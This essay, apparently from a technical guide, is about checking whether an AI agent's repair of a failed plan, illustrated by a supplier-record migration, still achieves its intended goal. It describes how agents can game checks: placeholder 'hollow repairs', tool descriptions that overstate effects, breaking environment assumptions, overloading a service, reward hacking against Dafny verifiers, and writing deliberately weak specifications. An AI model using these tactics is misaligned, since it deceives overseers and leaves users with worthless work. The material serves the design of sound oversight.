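This makes the test useful before approval. Suppose the manager runs it on the approved plan with the target condition "every record is marked migrated". Exporting, validating, cleaning and loading are all necessary to meet that condition, but reconciliation, correction, notification and archiving contribute nothing to it. Since the manager presumably wanted those four actions for a reason, the target condition is missing something. The test still wouldn't reveal that the condition allows placeholders, because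 cleaning already appears necessary for filling the fields.

### Who describes the effects

All of these checks rely on a description of what each action does. Suppose the agent writes a new script during the repair, names it "confirm bank details" and declares that it produces confirmed details, but the script fills the fields with zeros. Based on that declaration, the causal-link check passes because an action supplies the required condition, the validation check passes because the cleaning task has both its outputs, and the justification check passes because the goal needs the script. The hollow repair can pass all three checks even if the agent isn't being deceptive and has misunderstood its own code.

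The manager can prevent part of this by locking the descriptions of existing tools before the repair. New tools are harder to handle because a legitimate repair may well need one. The checker could let the agent use a new tool but give no credit for the tool's effects until there is independent evidence of them, such as an early test by the payment system.

Even an accurate tool description is only a prediction of the tool's effect, so the checker still has to observe that effect before counting it as delivered.

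### Putting a price on changing the plan

Tewari's theory covers the choice an agent faces after a failure. It can repair the plan, replan from scratch, or abandon the goal, for instance by handing the problem to a person. Let $n$ be the number of remaining actions and $d$ the share of them that the failure affects. The values of the three options are

$$U_{\text{repair}} = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma n\,\delta_R(d),$$
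$$U_{\text{replan}} = V - c_P - \sigma n\,\delta_P,$$
$$U_{\text{abandon}} = W.$$

$V$ is the value of the best plan now available, and $\Delta(d)$ is how much worse the repaired plan would be. $c_R(d)$ and $c_P$ measure the computation needed to repair and to replan. $n\,\delta_R(d)$ and $n\,\delta_P$ are the distances of the repaired plan and the new plan from the current one, and $\sigma$ is the penalty per unit of distance. Tewari assumes that as the damage $d$ grows, repair takes more computation, moves further from the current plan and produces a worse plan. Repair is then the best choice up to some level of damage, beyond which the agent should replan or abandon the goal. If $\sigma$ is high enough, repair is better than replanning at every level of damage.

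The damage includes actions that depend on a broken one. In the migration, each remaining action needs the one before it, so a failure in cleaning damages all six. Tewari treats this as a worst case. If the agent finds a substitute with the same effect, as in the honest repair, the other five actions remain usable.

The penalty $\sigma$ measures change in a plan's form. It represents the effort of re-reading the plan and coordinating with others, and Tewari suggests applying it to the action-set difference that Fox and colleagues used. By that measure, the honest repair incurs a penalty of $4\sigma$, and the hollow one incurs $2\sigma$ or none.

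A fixed cost for re-approval can make this worse. Tewari considers a cost of $\sigma_0$ for any revision plus $\sigma_1$ for each changed action. If a review costs 10 units and each changed action costs 2, the honest repair costs 18. The hollow repair costs 0 if the comparison uses only names, because the system doesn't register a revision. An agent that minimizes this cost would favor changes that the measure can't detect.

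The theory accounts for a plan's purpose only through the value of the finished work. With 600 unusable records, the quality gap $\Delta$ should be large enough to rule out the hollow repair. But Tewari notes that a deployed system can observe $\Delta$ only through occasional audits that try both repair and replanning on the same failure. Unless an audit or some other check has revealed the gap, the theory will favor the hollow repair.

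A penalty for changing the plan can still be useful for agents that revise their plans too readily. Tewari proves that as replanning becomes effortless, the burden on other people and agents is the only remaining reason to keep a plan. Without a penalty, the agent would replan after every disturbance, and somebody might have to read each new plan. Tewari checked the results numerically on thousands of generated cases and compared them loosely with published experiments, but did not test deployed agents.

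### Preserving the text or the objective

In *PLAN-AND-PATCH*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep most of a plan's text unchanged when repairing it. When execution fails, a separate model selects the faulty region and explains the problem. The planner then rewrites that region and keeps everything before and after it word for word. The planner is a diffusion language model, which fills gaps using the text on both sides instead of writing only from left to right.

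On Natural Plan, a benchmark of travel and scheduling problems that neither model had been trained on, the diffusion model repaired 53.7% of plans and a left-to-right model repaired 27.0%. After training on household and crafting tasks, the two repaired plans about equally well, with the left-to-right model slightly ahead. The advantage of filling gaps may therefore depend on how much the planner has been trained on the tasks.

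In the migration, both repairs could preserve the plan's form by leaving every word outside the cleaning step unchanged. An instruction to "load the cleaned records" would remain even if the records contained placeholders. Each step in these plans also lists an expected observation, which a checker could compare with what happened. But the planner writes the expectation too, and could put "file saved" where the manager needs "bank details confirmed".

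Kumar and colleagues do test whether executing the repaired plan reaches the goal in the household and crafting tasks, so their success rates there measure more than how much text the repair preserved. But they start each repaired plan from the task's original state, and the migration agent cannot do that after loading 400 records.

*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check whether a repaired task keeps its original purpose. The system builds professional tasks for training agents, so it repairs those tasks rather than plans in progress. A test agent attempts each task and reports missing or contradictory information. If the problem prevents completion, another model edits the request or its reference files. A separate review then compares the result with the original intent and construction plan to check whether it keeps the core objective, the essential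 operations and the substantive requirements for the deliverable.

One task asks an agent to compare the costs of several carton suppliers and recommend one. Adding a missing freight charge of $0.15 per carton is a legitimate repair. Removing the comparison, or putting the finished recommendation in the files, would also make the task easier to complete, but only by removing the work the task was meant to require. The review exists to stop repairs like these, which have the same flaw as the placeholders.

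Zeng and colleagues compared sets of 5,000 tasks built with and without the repair stage. Leaked answers or shortcuts appeared in 3.36% of the tasks built without it and 0.84% of those built with it. In paired test runs, the average number of turns rose slightly after repair, from 57.67 to 58.35. It would probably have fallen if the repairs had often removed work. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the review works. The repair stage also includes the test runs and the edits, so the figures don't show how often the reviewer would accept a hollow repair.

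A reviewer of this kind could notice that "clean by filling with default values" doesn't clean anything, even if nobody had thought to forbid placeholders. It would be less likely to notice the problem if the repaired plan called the step only "normalize bank details". The reviewer therefore needs to see the tool's settings or code and a sample of the resulting records, not just the agent's description. The reviewer in WorkFactory also had an easier job than one checking a plan-repair agent might have, because Zeng and colleagues were not training the model that made the repairs to win the reviewer's approval.

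## Writing the goal as a formal condition

The causal-link and validation checks work only if someone has written down what the plan has to deliver. If the manager writes this as a formal condition, the agent can prove that the repaired plan meets it, which is the strongest certificate available. A program checks every step of the proof, so a mistake in the reasoning won't pass.

The goal usually has two parts. A precondition $Pre(x)$ describes the starting states $x$ from which the plan must work, and a postcondition $Post(x,y)$ describes the end states $y$ that count as success. The condition accepts a start and an end if the implication

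$$Pre(x) \Rightarrow Post(x,y)$$

is true, and the proof shows that it is true for everything the plan can do. In Dafny, programmers write preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`.

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) points out that a verified program satisfies the specification it came with, which may not be what anyone intended. A repaired plan can therefore provably meet its formal goal condition without doing the intended task.

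### Conditions that accept too much

In Tan's thesis, the postcondition for a programming task called Cowbell Packing requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies it. The equivalent condition for the migration would be "every record in the new system has something in its bank-details field", and 600 placeholders would satisfy that.

Weak conditions can look thorough. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that finds the largest number in a list, with the postcondition that the result is no smaller than any number in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 the answer is 5, but the condition also accepts 100. The postcondition should also require the result to be in the list.

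The same example has a precondition that the list isn't empty. For an empty list, $Pre$ is false, so the implication is true whatever the program returns. An overly strict precondition therefore weakens the goal, just as an overly loose requirement on the end state does. A migration goal that begins "if all records have passed validation" requires nothing for the 600 faulty records.

### Conditions that hold because the case never arises

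A system that cannot receive requests vacuously satisfies the condition "every request receives an answer", because there are no requests to answer. In the migration, the condition might be "whenever validation flags a record, the agent corrects it before loading". A repair that turns validation off satisfies this condition because no records are flagged.

Hardware engineers ran into this problem when they used model checking, in which a program explores every state a design can reach to check whether a condition holds. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of conditions passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the condition or the model of the environment. Their report summarized experience at one company and was not a controlled study, but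 20% is a high rate for people who wrote such conditions professionally.

To detect a vacuous pass, the checker replaces one part of the condition with whatever makes the whole condition hardest to satisfy. If the system still passes, that part made no difference. Let $r$ mean that a request arrives and $g$ that the system grants one. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "now or later", the condition is

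$$\mathbf{G}(r \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,g).$$

Replacing $g$ with "false" gives $\mathbf{G}\,\neg r$, which means no request ever arrives. Replacing $r$ with "true" gives $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,g$, which means grants keep coming whether or not there are requests. A system that satisfies either stronger condition satisfies the original vacuously. If it satisfies neither, the checker can produce an "interesting witness" for each replacement, an execution in which the replaced part mattered.

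If $r$ is "flagged" and $g$ is "corrected", the first replacement exposes the repair that turned validation off. But one witness is enough to satisfy it, so a repair could pass by validating a single faulty record, correcting it properly and skipping validation for the other 599. A repair could also leave validation on and "correct" each flagged record with a placeholder, and that pass would not be vacuous.

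Cowbell Packing also passes vacuity detection. Its postcondition has only one part, and replacing that part with "false" produces a condition that the program fails. Vacuity detection finds parts of a condition that don't affect the result, but the problem with "at least 0" is that a part is missing.

The check can also raise a false alarm when a plan covers a fixed set of records. If none of the records is faulty, validation has nothing to flag, and an honest repair passes vacuously. Someone should investigate a vacuous pass before rejecting the repair.

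### Building systems that pass for a better reason

Vacuity matters even more when a program writes the system as well as checking it. In reactive synthesis, a tool constructs a system that satisfies a given condition, but it does not favor sensible systems over degenerate ones. A standard example is an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. It must eventually grant every request and never grant both clients at once. The smallest solution has two states and grants each client the resource in turn, regardless of requests.

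Non-vacuous synthesis requires the system to satisfy the condition $\varphi$ in every execution. It also requires at least one witness for each strengthened version of $\varphi$, meaning an execution that violates that version. The arbiter therefore needs an execution in which grants to the first client eventually stop, and another in which grants to the second eventually stop. The two-state solution has neither. The tool finds such executions using a ranking function that counts down along the chosen path.

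After finding one non-vacuous system, the tool can look for a better one. It treats system $M'$ as less vacuous than $M$ if every input that gives an interesting witness in $M$ also gives one in $M'$, and so does at least one other input. Some conditions have a best system by this measure. Others have several that cannot be compared with each other, or an endless series of larger and less vacuous systems, so the user has to decide when to stop.

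The method's developers conjecture that a non-vacuous system is likely to be closer to what the user intended. They concede that this is hard to prove, because no industrial users specify real systems for synthesis. Instead, they removed some requirements from the complete specifications of three arbiters and ran the tool on what was left. In all three cases, the tool built a system that met the full specification after one to four rounds of improvement.

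The test is clever, but its requirements suited the method. In at least two of the three, the missing part would have prevented unnecessary grants, and demanding executions in which grants stop pushes towards preventing them. The researchers also say that recovery isn't guaranteed in general. For the migration, the method might avoid a plan that overwrites all 1,000 records to correct the faulty ones, but it couldn't infer that a bank account has to belong to the right supplier.

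### Making the assumption false

Few plans can promise anything unconditionally. The migration depends on the network and on other people's software, so a realistic certificate says that *if* the environment behaves as assumed, the plan delivers what it guarantees:

$$\text{assumption} \Rightarrow \text{guarantee}.$$

An agent can satisfy a goal of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" by delivering the guarantee or by making the assumption false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) illustrate the second way with a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured. If the team is losing near the end, the coach could keep the promise by injuring a player.

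Their formal example shows how a system can do this by inaction. It makes two assumptions about the environment:

- requests keep arriving forever, and
- after each request, no further request arrives until the system has granted one.

The guarantee is that the system grants every request at the next step. If the system never grants anything, then after the first request the second assumption forbids any more requests, while the first assumption requires more. The environment has to break one of them, so the implication is true even though the system has granted nothing.

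A migration agent could do the same with a bank-verification service. If the certificate assumes that the service stays available, the agent can send thousands of calls a minute, on purpose or through a badly written retry loop, until the service blocks it.

Bloem and colleagues describe approaches to synthesis by how desirable each outcome is. The numbers below only rank the outcomes within a column.

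| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption false, guarantee broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assumption true, guarantee broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumption false, guarantee kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumption true, guarantee kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under the standard ranking, a coach who injures a player does as well as a coach who wins. The error-resilient ranking rewards the system for keeping its guarantee even after the assumption has failed. Under the cooperative ranking, the worst outcome is breaking both the assumption and the guarantee.

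GR(1), a widely used class of specifications, partly prevents the trick. It requires a system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions. The system that grants nothing then fails, because it misses the grant required in the step after a request, when the environment has done nothing wrong. If the guarantee requires only that a grant come *eventually*, the trick works again, because there is no moment at which the system has broken the guarantee. A deadline is therefore useful, even though it can't detect placeholders.

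A stricter rule requires the system never to prevent the environment from meeting the assumption. One way to ensure this is to check, before building anything, that the environment could meet the assumption whatever the system did. Bloem and colleagues consider that condition rather strong. The bank-verification service would fail it, because enough calls can overload almost any service. A manager could more easily limit the number of calls and leave the assumption unchanged.

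Plan repair makes this problem worse, because a repair usually begins just after an assumption has failed. Suppose the manager approved "if the cleaning tool works, all 1,000 records will be usable by 18:00". Once the tool breaks, this statement is true whatever the agent does. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at once. When the 101st arrives, the system can stop serving all of them without violating its specification.

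The certificate for a repaired plan therefore has to keep the original guarantee and drop the failed assumption. If the repair needs a new assumption, such as "the replacement tool works", somebody other than the agent should approve it, because an agent that can add assumptions freely can add one it knows is false.

Bloem and colleagues claim very little about intent. They call correctness under assumptions "a very incomplete notion of what is desirable" and argue that every approach they review falls short of at least one of their goals. They wrote the paper to raise questions, and a certificate writer shouldn't expect any one of these approaches to settle the question of intent.

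### Refinements that do nothing

Another way to state the goal is to describe an ideal process and require the repaired plan to refine it, meaning the plan may do only what the ideal process allows. The strength of this requirement depends on what the checker compares.

CSP, a notation that Hoare introduced for describing communicating processes, offers several comparisons. The simplest looks at traces, the finite sequences of visible events that a process can perform. A process $Q$ refines $P$ if

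$$\text{traces}(Q) \subseteq \text{traces}(P).$$

Let $P$ export the records, then load them, then stop. Its traces are the empty sequence, "export", and "export, load". An idle process has only the empty sequence as a trace. Every process has that trace before it acts, so the idle process refines $P$ and every other specification. Comparing traces checks only safety, which an idle agent satisfies because it never does anything forbidden.

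A richer comparison also records refusals. A *failure* is a pair $(s, X)$, meaning that after the trace $s$ the process can refuse every event in the set $X$. The idle process can refuse "export" at the start, but $P$ cannot, so the idle process has a failure that $P$ lacks and the comparison rules it out.

This still passes an agent that stays busy but achieves nothing. Suppose the agent polls the cleaning tool's status forever, and the specification treats polling as an internal step. The standard version of the comparison records refusals only when a process can take no further internal step, and this agent always can. It therefore has no recorded refusals and only the empty trace, so it too refines every specification. The failures-divergences comparison closes this gap by also recording where a process can run forever on internal steps.

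Even that comparison accepts an idle plan if the ideal process is allowed to halt at the start, as a customer service plan might be. It also compares only the names of events, so a hollow repair that performs "export" and then "load" matches $P$ perfectly, regardless of what it loads.

### Training a model against a proof checker

Tan tried to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write verified programs, and the results include good examples of what happens when the formal conditions are weak. For each task, the model received a description in ordinary language, a formal specification in Dafny and an empty method to fill in. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming problems, with 618 used for training and 265 held out for testing.

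A program received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny could not verify it, and 0 otherwise. Tan anticipated some cheating, so a program also received 0 if it changed the preconditions or postconditions, or used a command that makes Dafny skip a proof.

The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. This average can overstate the share of programs that passed verification, because programs that compiled but failed verification still earned 0.1. At the peak, the share verified was between about 53%, if every unverified program compiled ($(0.581 - 0.1)/0.9$), and 58%, if none did. By the end of training, the reward had risen to 0.752 on the training tasks but fallen to 0.539 on the held-out ones.

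Tan then read the outputs logged at each test for the five held-out tasks. The programs had quickly become short and repetitive, and two faults in the specifications explained many of the passes. One was the weak postcondition of Cowbell Packing, which the model satisfied by returning 0. The model was given the description of the real puzzle, but the reward didn't depend on it.

The other fault was a leaked answer. A task about the remaining area of a farm required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. The same file defined that function as $ab - a - b + 1$, so the model just called it.

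These two faults matter differently to someone approving a repair. Returning 0 accomplishes nothing, but calling the function gives the correct area. The call defeats the purpose of a programming exercise, but it would satisfy a farmer who wanted the number. Similarly, if a tested routine for cleaning supplier records already existed, calling it would be a legitimate repair and probably the best one.

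The safeguards could not have caught either fault. Tan defines "strict success" as a verified program that preserves the specification and avoids the forbidden commands, and a program that returns 0 meets all three requirements. Protecting a condition from the agent is necessary, but it does not correct a condition that was badly written.

To get better tasks, Tan turned to a larger benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each Dafny task on how faithfully its specification matched the description, how much of the answer the specification leaked, and how hard the task was. The filter cut 2,334 tasks to 1,149. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS passed, which suggests that the first run had used some of the weakest tasks. But the filter also required a minimum difficulty, so some of the rejected tasks may only have been too easy.

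Training on the filtered tasks raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, but the reward fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Tan interprets the lower scores as a sign that the filtered tasks gave a stricter reward that was closer to real ability.

That is plausible, but the fall from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the first result came from weak specifications. The two runs used different training tasks, held-out tasks and answer formats, and the filter deliberately removed easy tasks. A better comparison would test the first model on its original held-out tasks with the specifications repaired. The five logged tasks show that some of the first model's passes met the specification without doing the task, but they are too few to estimate what share did.

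Weak tasks were only part of the difficulty, and better feedback evidently helped once they were filtered out. In a later run, the model could see Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts at each task, and the verified pass rate on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### Letting the agent write the condition

A manager who can't write formal conditions may ask a model to draft them. This creates an incentive to draft weak conditions, because they are easier to prove.

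In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Dafny specifications for existing programs. When the researchers rewarded specifications that compiled and passed the verifier, more specifications passed, but their quality kept falling. The models left out clauses that were hard to verify and wrote trivial ones.

They stopped the decline by comparing each specification with a reference. Writing $Ref$ for the reference and $Gen$ for the model's version, the extra reward required two implications:

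$$Ref_{pre} \Rightarrow Gen_{pre},$$
$$Ref_{pre} \Rightarrow (Gen_{post} \Rightarrow Ref_{post}).$$

The model's version therefore had to cover at least the same starting states and guarantee at least as much about the result. This check catches any way in which the model's version is weaker than the reference, but it misses weaknesses that the reference shares. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the references used in training.

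Huang and colleagues describe a flawed reference specification for a program that searches a list for an item by name. The specification required the item to be in the list if the program reports "found", but it set no condition for reporting "not found", so a program that always reports "not found" would satisfy it.

### Testing a condition with wrong answers

SpecRL, the training method that Huang and colleagues developed for the same task, replaces the reference with tests. The software runs the original program on chosen inputs to get the right outputs, and a language model then proposes plausible wrong ones. A good specification should reject the wrong outputs. For the program that finds the largest number, four of the tests were:

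| List | Right output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The weak specification requires a non-empty list and a result no smaller than any number in it. The stronger one drops the non-empty requirement but adds that the result must be in the list if the list isn't empty. Both pass the verifier, but the weak one scores 1/4 on the tests and the stronger one scores 3/4.

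A specification scores 0.5 for compiling and passing the verifier, and up to 0.5 more depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Under this rule alone, `ensures true`, a postcondition that accepts everything, would score 0.5, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would score only 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to trivial specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. They also give zero if the model changes the program or inserts an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.

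The zero-reward rules cover known forms of cheating. A rule that looked only for the words `ensures true` would miss `ensures m == m`, which means the same thing. The tests are more general because they depend on what a specification accepts, not how it is worded. They would expose any tautology, including `ensures m == m`, because it rejects none of the wrong outputs. They would also expose Cowbell Packing if at least one of the wrong outputs was a positive number.

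In the search example, the reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A specification from the reference-based method rejected five, which already earned it full marks because it was provably stronger than the reference. The SpecRL specification rejected all eight.

Results were more modest on a benchmark of long programs that Huang and colleagues didn't use for training. Specifications from the 7-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, up from 18.2% before this training.

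Rejecting wrong outputs is also a poor target by itself, because a specification that rejects everything would score perfectly on the tests and be useless. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed the verifier than before training.

The tests can't find every weakness either. The benchmark had between 12 and 13 tests per program on average. Suppose a specification accepts 5% of wrong outputs, and the tests are 12 wrong outputs drawn at random. The chance that all 12 miss the weakness is $0.95^{12}$, or about 54%. The real tests should do better because they aim at likely weaknesses. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that passing them all proves nothing about corner cases the tests leave out.

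A deeper limit is that the right outputs come from running the existing program, so the tests only show whether a specification describes that program accurately. If the program fills bank details with zeros, the best possible specification will require exactly that and reject any other behavior.

### Asking a model whether a condition is trivial

In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found weak conditions while preparing a benchmark for a system that repairs proofs about Rust programs. Many tasks from one source had preconditions and postconditions that were always true, which made the programs trivial to verify. To filter these out, they asked a language model whether each task's specification made the program trivial, repeated the question five times with slightly different wording and took the majority answer. This left 67 tasks.

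A judge of this kind doesn't rely on a list of forbidden phrases, so it can recognize `ensures m == m` and perhaps "at least 0". But it checked whether the specification was trivial, and a nontrivial condition can still accept 100 as the largest number in a list whose maximum is 5. Voting removes some random errors but doesn't help when the model overlooks the same weakness every time. The filter also ran once, on tasks that nobody was optimizing to pass it, whereas an agent's repairs might be optimized to do so.

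Yang and colleagues warn that users of EXVERUS may mistake passing the verifier for correct intent, and recommend human review when the stakes are high.

### Trying wrong end states on the migration

The manager has no correct program to run, but can still test with wrong answers. Before approving a target condition, the manager lists some unacceptable end states and checks whether the condition rejects them. For example, the payment system's trial run might check only that each account exists.

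| Unacceptable end state | "Every record is marked migrated" | "Every bank field is filled" | "Every record passes the trial run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record has no bank details | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| A record has "00000000" as its account number | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Two suppliers have each other's account numbers | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A supplier is missing from the new system | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

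The fourth row results from applying "every" only to the records in the new system. The condition should instead cover every supplier on the approved list, as with the progress measure and the deadline.

The third row needs an independent source, such as a bank service that matches account numbers to names. Without this exercise, the manager could easily have accepted the trial run as sufficient and sent two suppliers each other's payments. Seeding complete hollow repairs as well as wrong end states would test the rest of the certificate in the same way.

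## What theory says about adding more conditions

A manager who finds that a target condition accepts wrong account numbers will probably add a condition to reject them. Each added condition rules out some faulty plans, but it can also change which of the remaining plans the agent prefers.

Let $A$ be the set of plans that pass all the current conditions. A new condition can remove plans from $A$ but never add any. If $V(p)$ is the value of plan $p$ to the company and $A'$ is the smaller set, then

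$$\min_{p \in A'} V(p) \ge \min_{p \in A} V(p),$$

as long as some plan still passes. The worst plan that could win approval therefore can't get worse. The best one can't get better either, and a badly written condition may remove the honest repair.

Adding conditions can lead the agent to choose a worse plan. Suppose only three repairs of the migration are possible, and the agent submits whichever passing repair takes the least work. The figures are invented.

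| Repair | Cost to the agent | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A: fill faulty bank details with zeros | 1 | 0.3 |
| B: fill them with other suppliers' account numbers | 2 | 0.1 |
| Honest: look up the correct details | 5 | 1 |

At first the agent chooses A, and the company can still pay the 400 suppliers whose records were clean. The manager then adds the payment system's trial run as a check, which rejects zeros. The agent switches to B, the company pays the wrong suppliers, and the value falls to 0.1. If the manager also forbids any record from containing another supplier's account number, only the honest repair is left and the value rises to 1.

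The drop to 0.1 depends on the order in which the manager blocks plans. If the manager had blocked B first, the agent would have stayed with A and then moved straight to the honest repair. In general, the value of the chosen plan never falls if each new condition removes only the least valuable plan still accepted. Either the agent's choice is still accepted, or it was the worst plan and its replacement is at least as good. But managers tend to learn about a hollow repair when an agent submits it, so they first block the one that takes the least effort, regardless of its value.

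For an agent that minimizes cost, the conditions don't have to exclude every hollow plan. They work as long as every hollow plan that still passes costs more than the honest one. If the honest repair costs 5, the agent won't choose a hollow plan that costs 6. But if the certificate requires evidence that adds 2 to the cost of the honest repair, that repair costs 7 and the agent will choose the hollow plan, which still costs 6.

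"Cost" here means whatever the agent or its training economizes on, such as tokens, time or the difficulty of finding the plan. If an agent doesn't know how to do the honest repair, the cost of that repair is unlimited, so adding conditions will only lead the agent to another hollow repair or to no repair at all.

### Checks that honest work passes together

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives a more general version of this criterion. In its model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. An evaluator sees features that the actions produce, such as test scores, but not the actions themselves.

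Suppose one unit of effort on action $k$ contributes $\alpha_{ki}$ to feature $i$. For an action $j$ that the evaluator wants, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate the least effort on any mix of actions that would produce the same features:

$$\kappa_j = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\, y_k \ge \alpha_{ji} \ \text{for every feature } i.$$

Here $y_k$ is the effort on action $k$ in the replacement. An action can always replace itself, so $\kappa_j$ is at most 1. If it is below 1, the agent can produce the same features with less effort and spend the rest on raising them further. With these features, no scoring rule that rewards higher feature values, however elaborate, will get the agent to put any effort into action $j$. If $\kappa_j = 1$, some weighted sum of the features will get the agent to put all its effort there.

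The paper's example is a class with a test and homework. A unit of studying adds 2 to each score. A unit of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test score alone, and a unit of copying homework adds 3 to the homework score alone. A unit of cheating or copying raises one score more than a unit of studying does. But matching one unit of studying on both scores takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 in total. With the right weights on the two scores, the student does best by only studying. Combining two checks can therefore make honest work the best strategy, even when each check alone is easier to game than to pass honestly.

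If cheating and copying each added 5, replacing a unit of studying would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of a unit of effort, and no weights would make studying worthwhile. A third assignment with the same rates would raise the total to 6/5 and make studying worthwhile again. This is the best case for adding a condition, but it depends on each trick raising only one score. If a single trick adds 3 to every score, 2/3 of a unit of it replaces a unit of studying, however many assignments the teacher adds.

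The same calculation applies to a pass-or-fail certificate whose thresholds are set at the level honest work achieves. In the migration, looking up a supplier's real bank details would satisfy the trial run, a match between account number and name, and a comparison with past invoices. A hollow repair might need a separate trick to pass each one. The manager should look for checks like these and avoid adding one that accepts the same placeholders as an existing check.

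Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and that the agent optimizes perfectly, but a manager rarely knows how much effort the next trick will take. They also note that keeping the checks secret is not a reliable alternative, because an evaluation's decisions tend to reveal information about it.

### Effort that moves away from unchecked work

A new check can also draw effort away from work that still has no check. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using an employer who wants several things from one worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

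In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the employer pays a wage that rises linearly with noisy measurements of the results. When the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, a bonus for one task gives the worker a reason to take effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a home contractor. The customer can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. They prove that the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for punctuality would move all the contractor's attention to finishing on time.

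This result holds only if the worker will do some work without a bonus. Tasks also don't always compete. If effort on one task makes another easier, rewarding the first also helps the second. For example, looking up a supplier's registration to correct its bank details might also turn up its tax number. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe alternatives to rewards. The employer can restrict competing activities, or give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

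Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. They assume that the quality of a task has $N \ge 2$ parts, that the evaluation covers only $K < N$ of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort has a limit $B$. A fifth assumption, about tools, comes in only later. The quality of part $i$ is $g_i(e_i)$, where $e_i$ is the effort spent on it, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The agent maximizes

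$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde w_i\, g_i(e_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \le B,$$

with weights

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if part } i \text{ is checked,} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is the part's real value to the manager and $r_i$ is its reward in the evaluation. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the manager's real aims, drives the agent's behavior.

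Their main proposition compares the agent's division of effort with the best one for the manager. No unchecked part gets more effort than it would under the best division, and each gets strictly less if every part receives some effort under both divisions. The total value is also lower, because checking raises the weight of the checked parts relative to the others and the total effort is fixed.

An invented example shows what each additional check does. A task has three equally valuable parts, the agent has 12 units of effort, and the quality of each part is the square root of the effort spent on it. Checked parts have weight 1 and unchecked parts have weight 0.2, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.8$ with every $r_i$ and $w_i$ equal to 1. At the agent's optimum, extra effort brings the same weighted gain on every part, so $\tilde w_i / (2\sqrt{e_i})$ is equal across the parts and effort is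 proportional to the square of the weight.

| Parts checked | Effort on each checked part | Effort on each unchecked part | Total quality | Quality of the worst part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.11 | 0.44 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5.88 | 0.24 | 5.34 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 4.00 | – | 6.00 | 2.00 |

The second and third checks both help if the value of the task is the sum of its parts, but if the task is only as good as its worst part, the second check makes the result worse because it draws effort away from the third part, which still has no check. Filling in a supplier record is a task of this second kind, since the record is useless without the right account number. A manager who adds checks one at a time may therefore see results get worse until the last important part has a check.

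### What the agent does when nobody checks

The table leaves out the case with no checks, where all three weights are 0.2. The agent then divides its effort equally and produces the same 6.00 and 2.00 as with three checks. In the model, therefore, adding the first check only does harm. Wang and Huang's proposition holds only if the evaluation covers at least one part.

This is the fixed-wage result again, and it assumes that the agent always spends its whole budget on the task. The cost-minimizing agent from the first example would do nothing without a check. Most real agents probably fall between these two, so a manager can't tell from theory alone whether a first, partial check will help. That depends on how the agent works when nothing is checked, and Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation.

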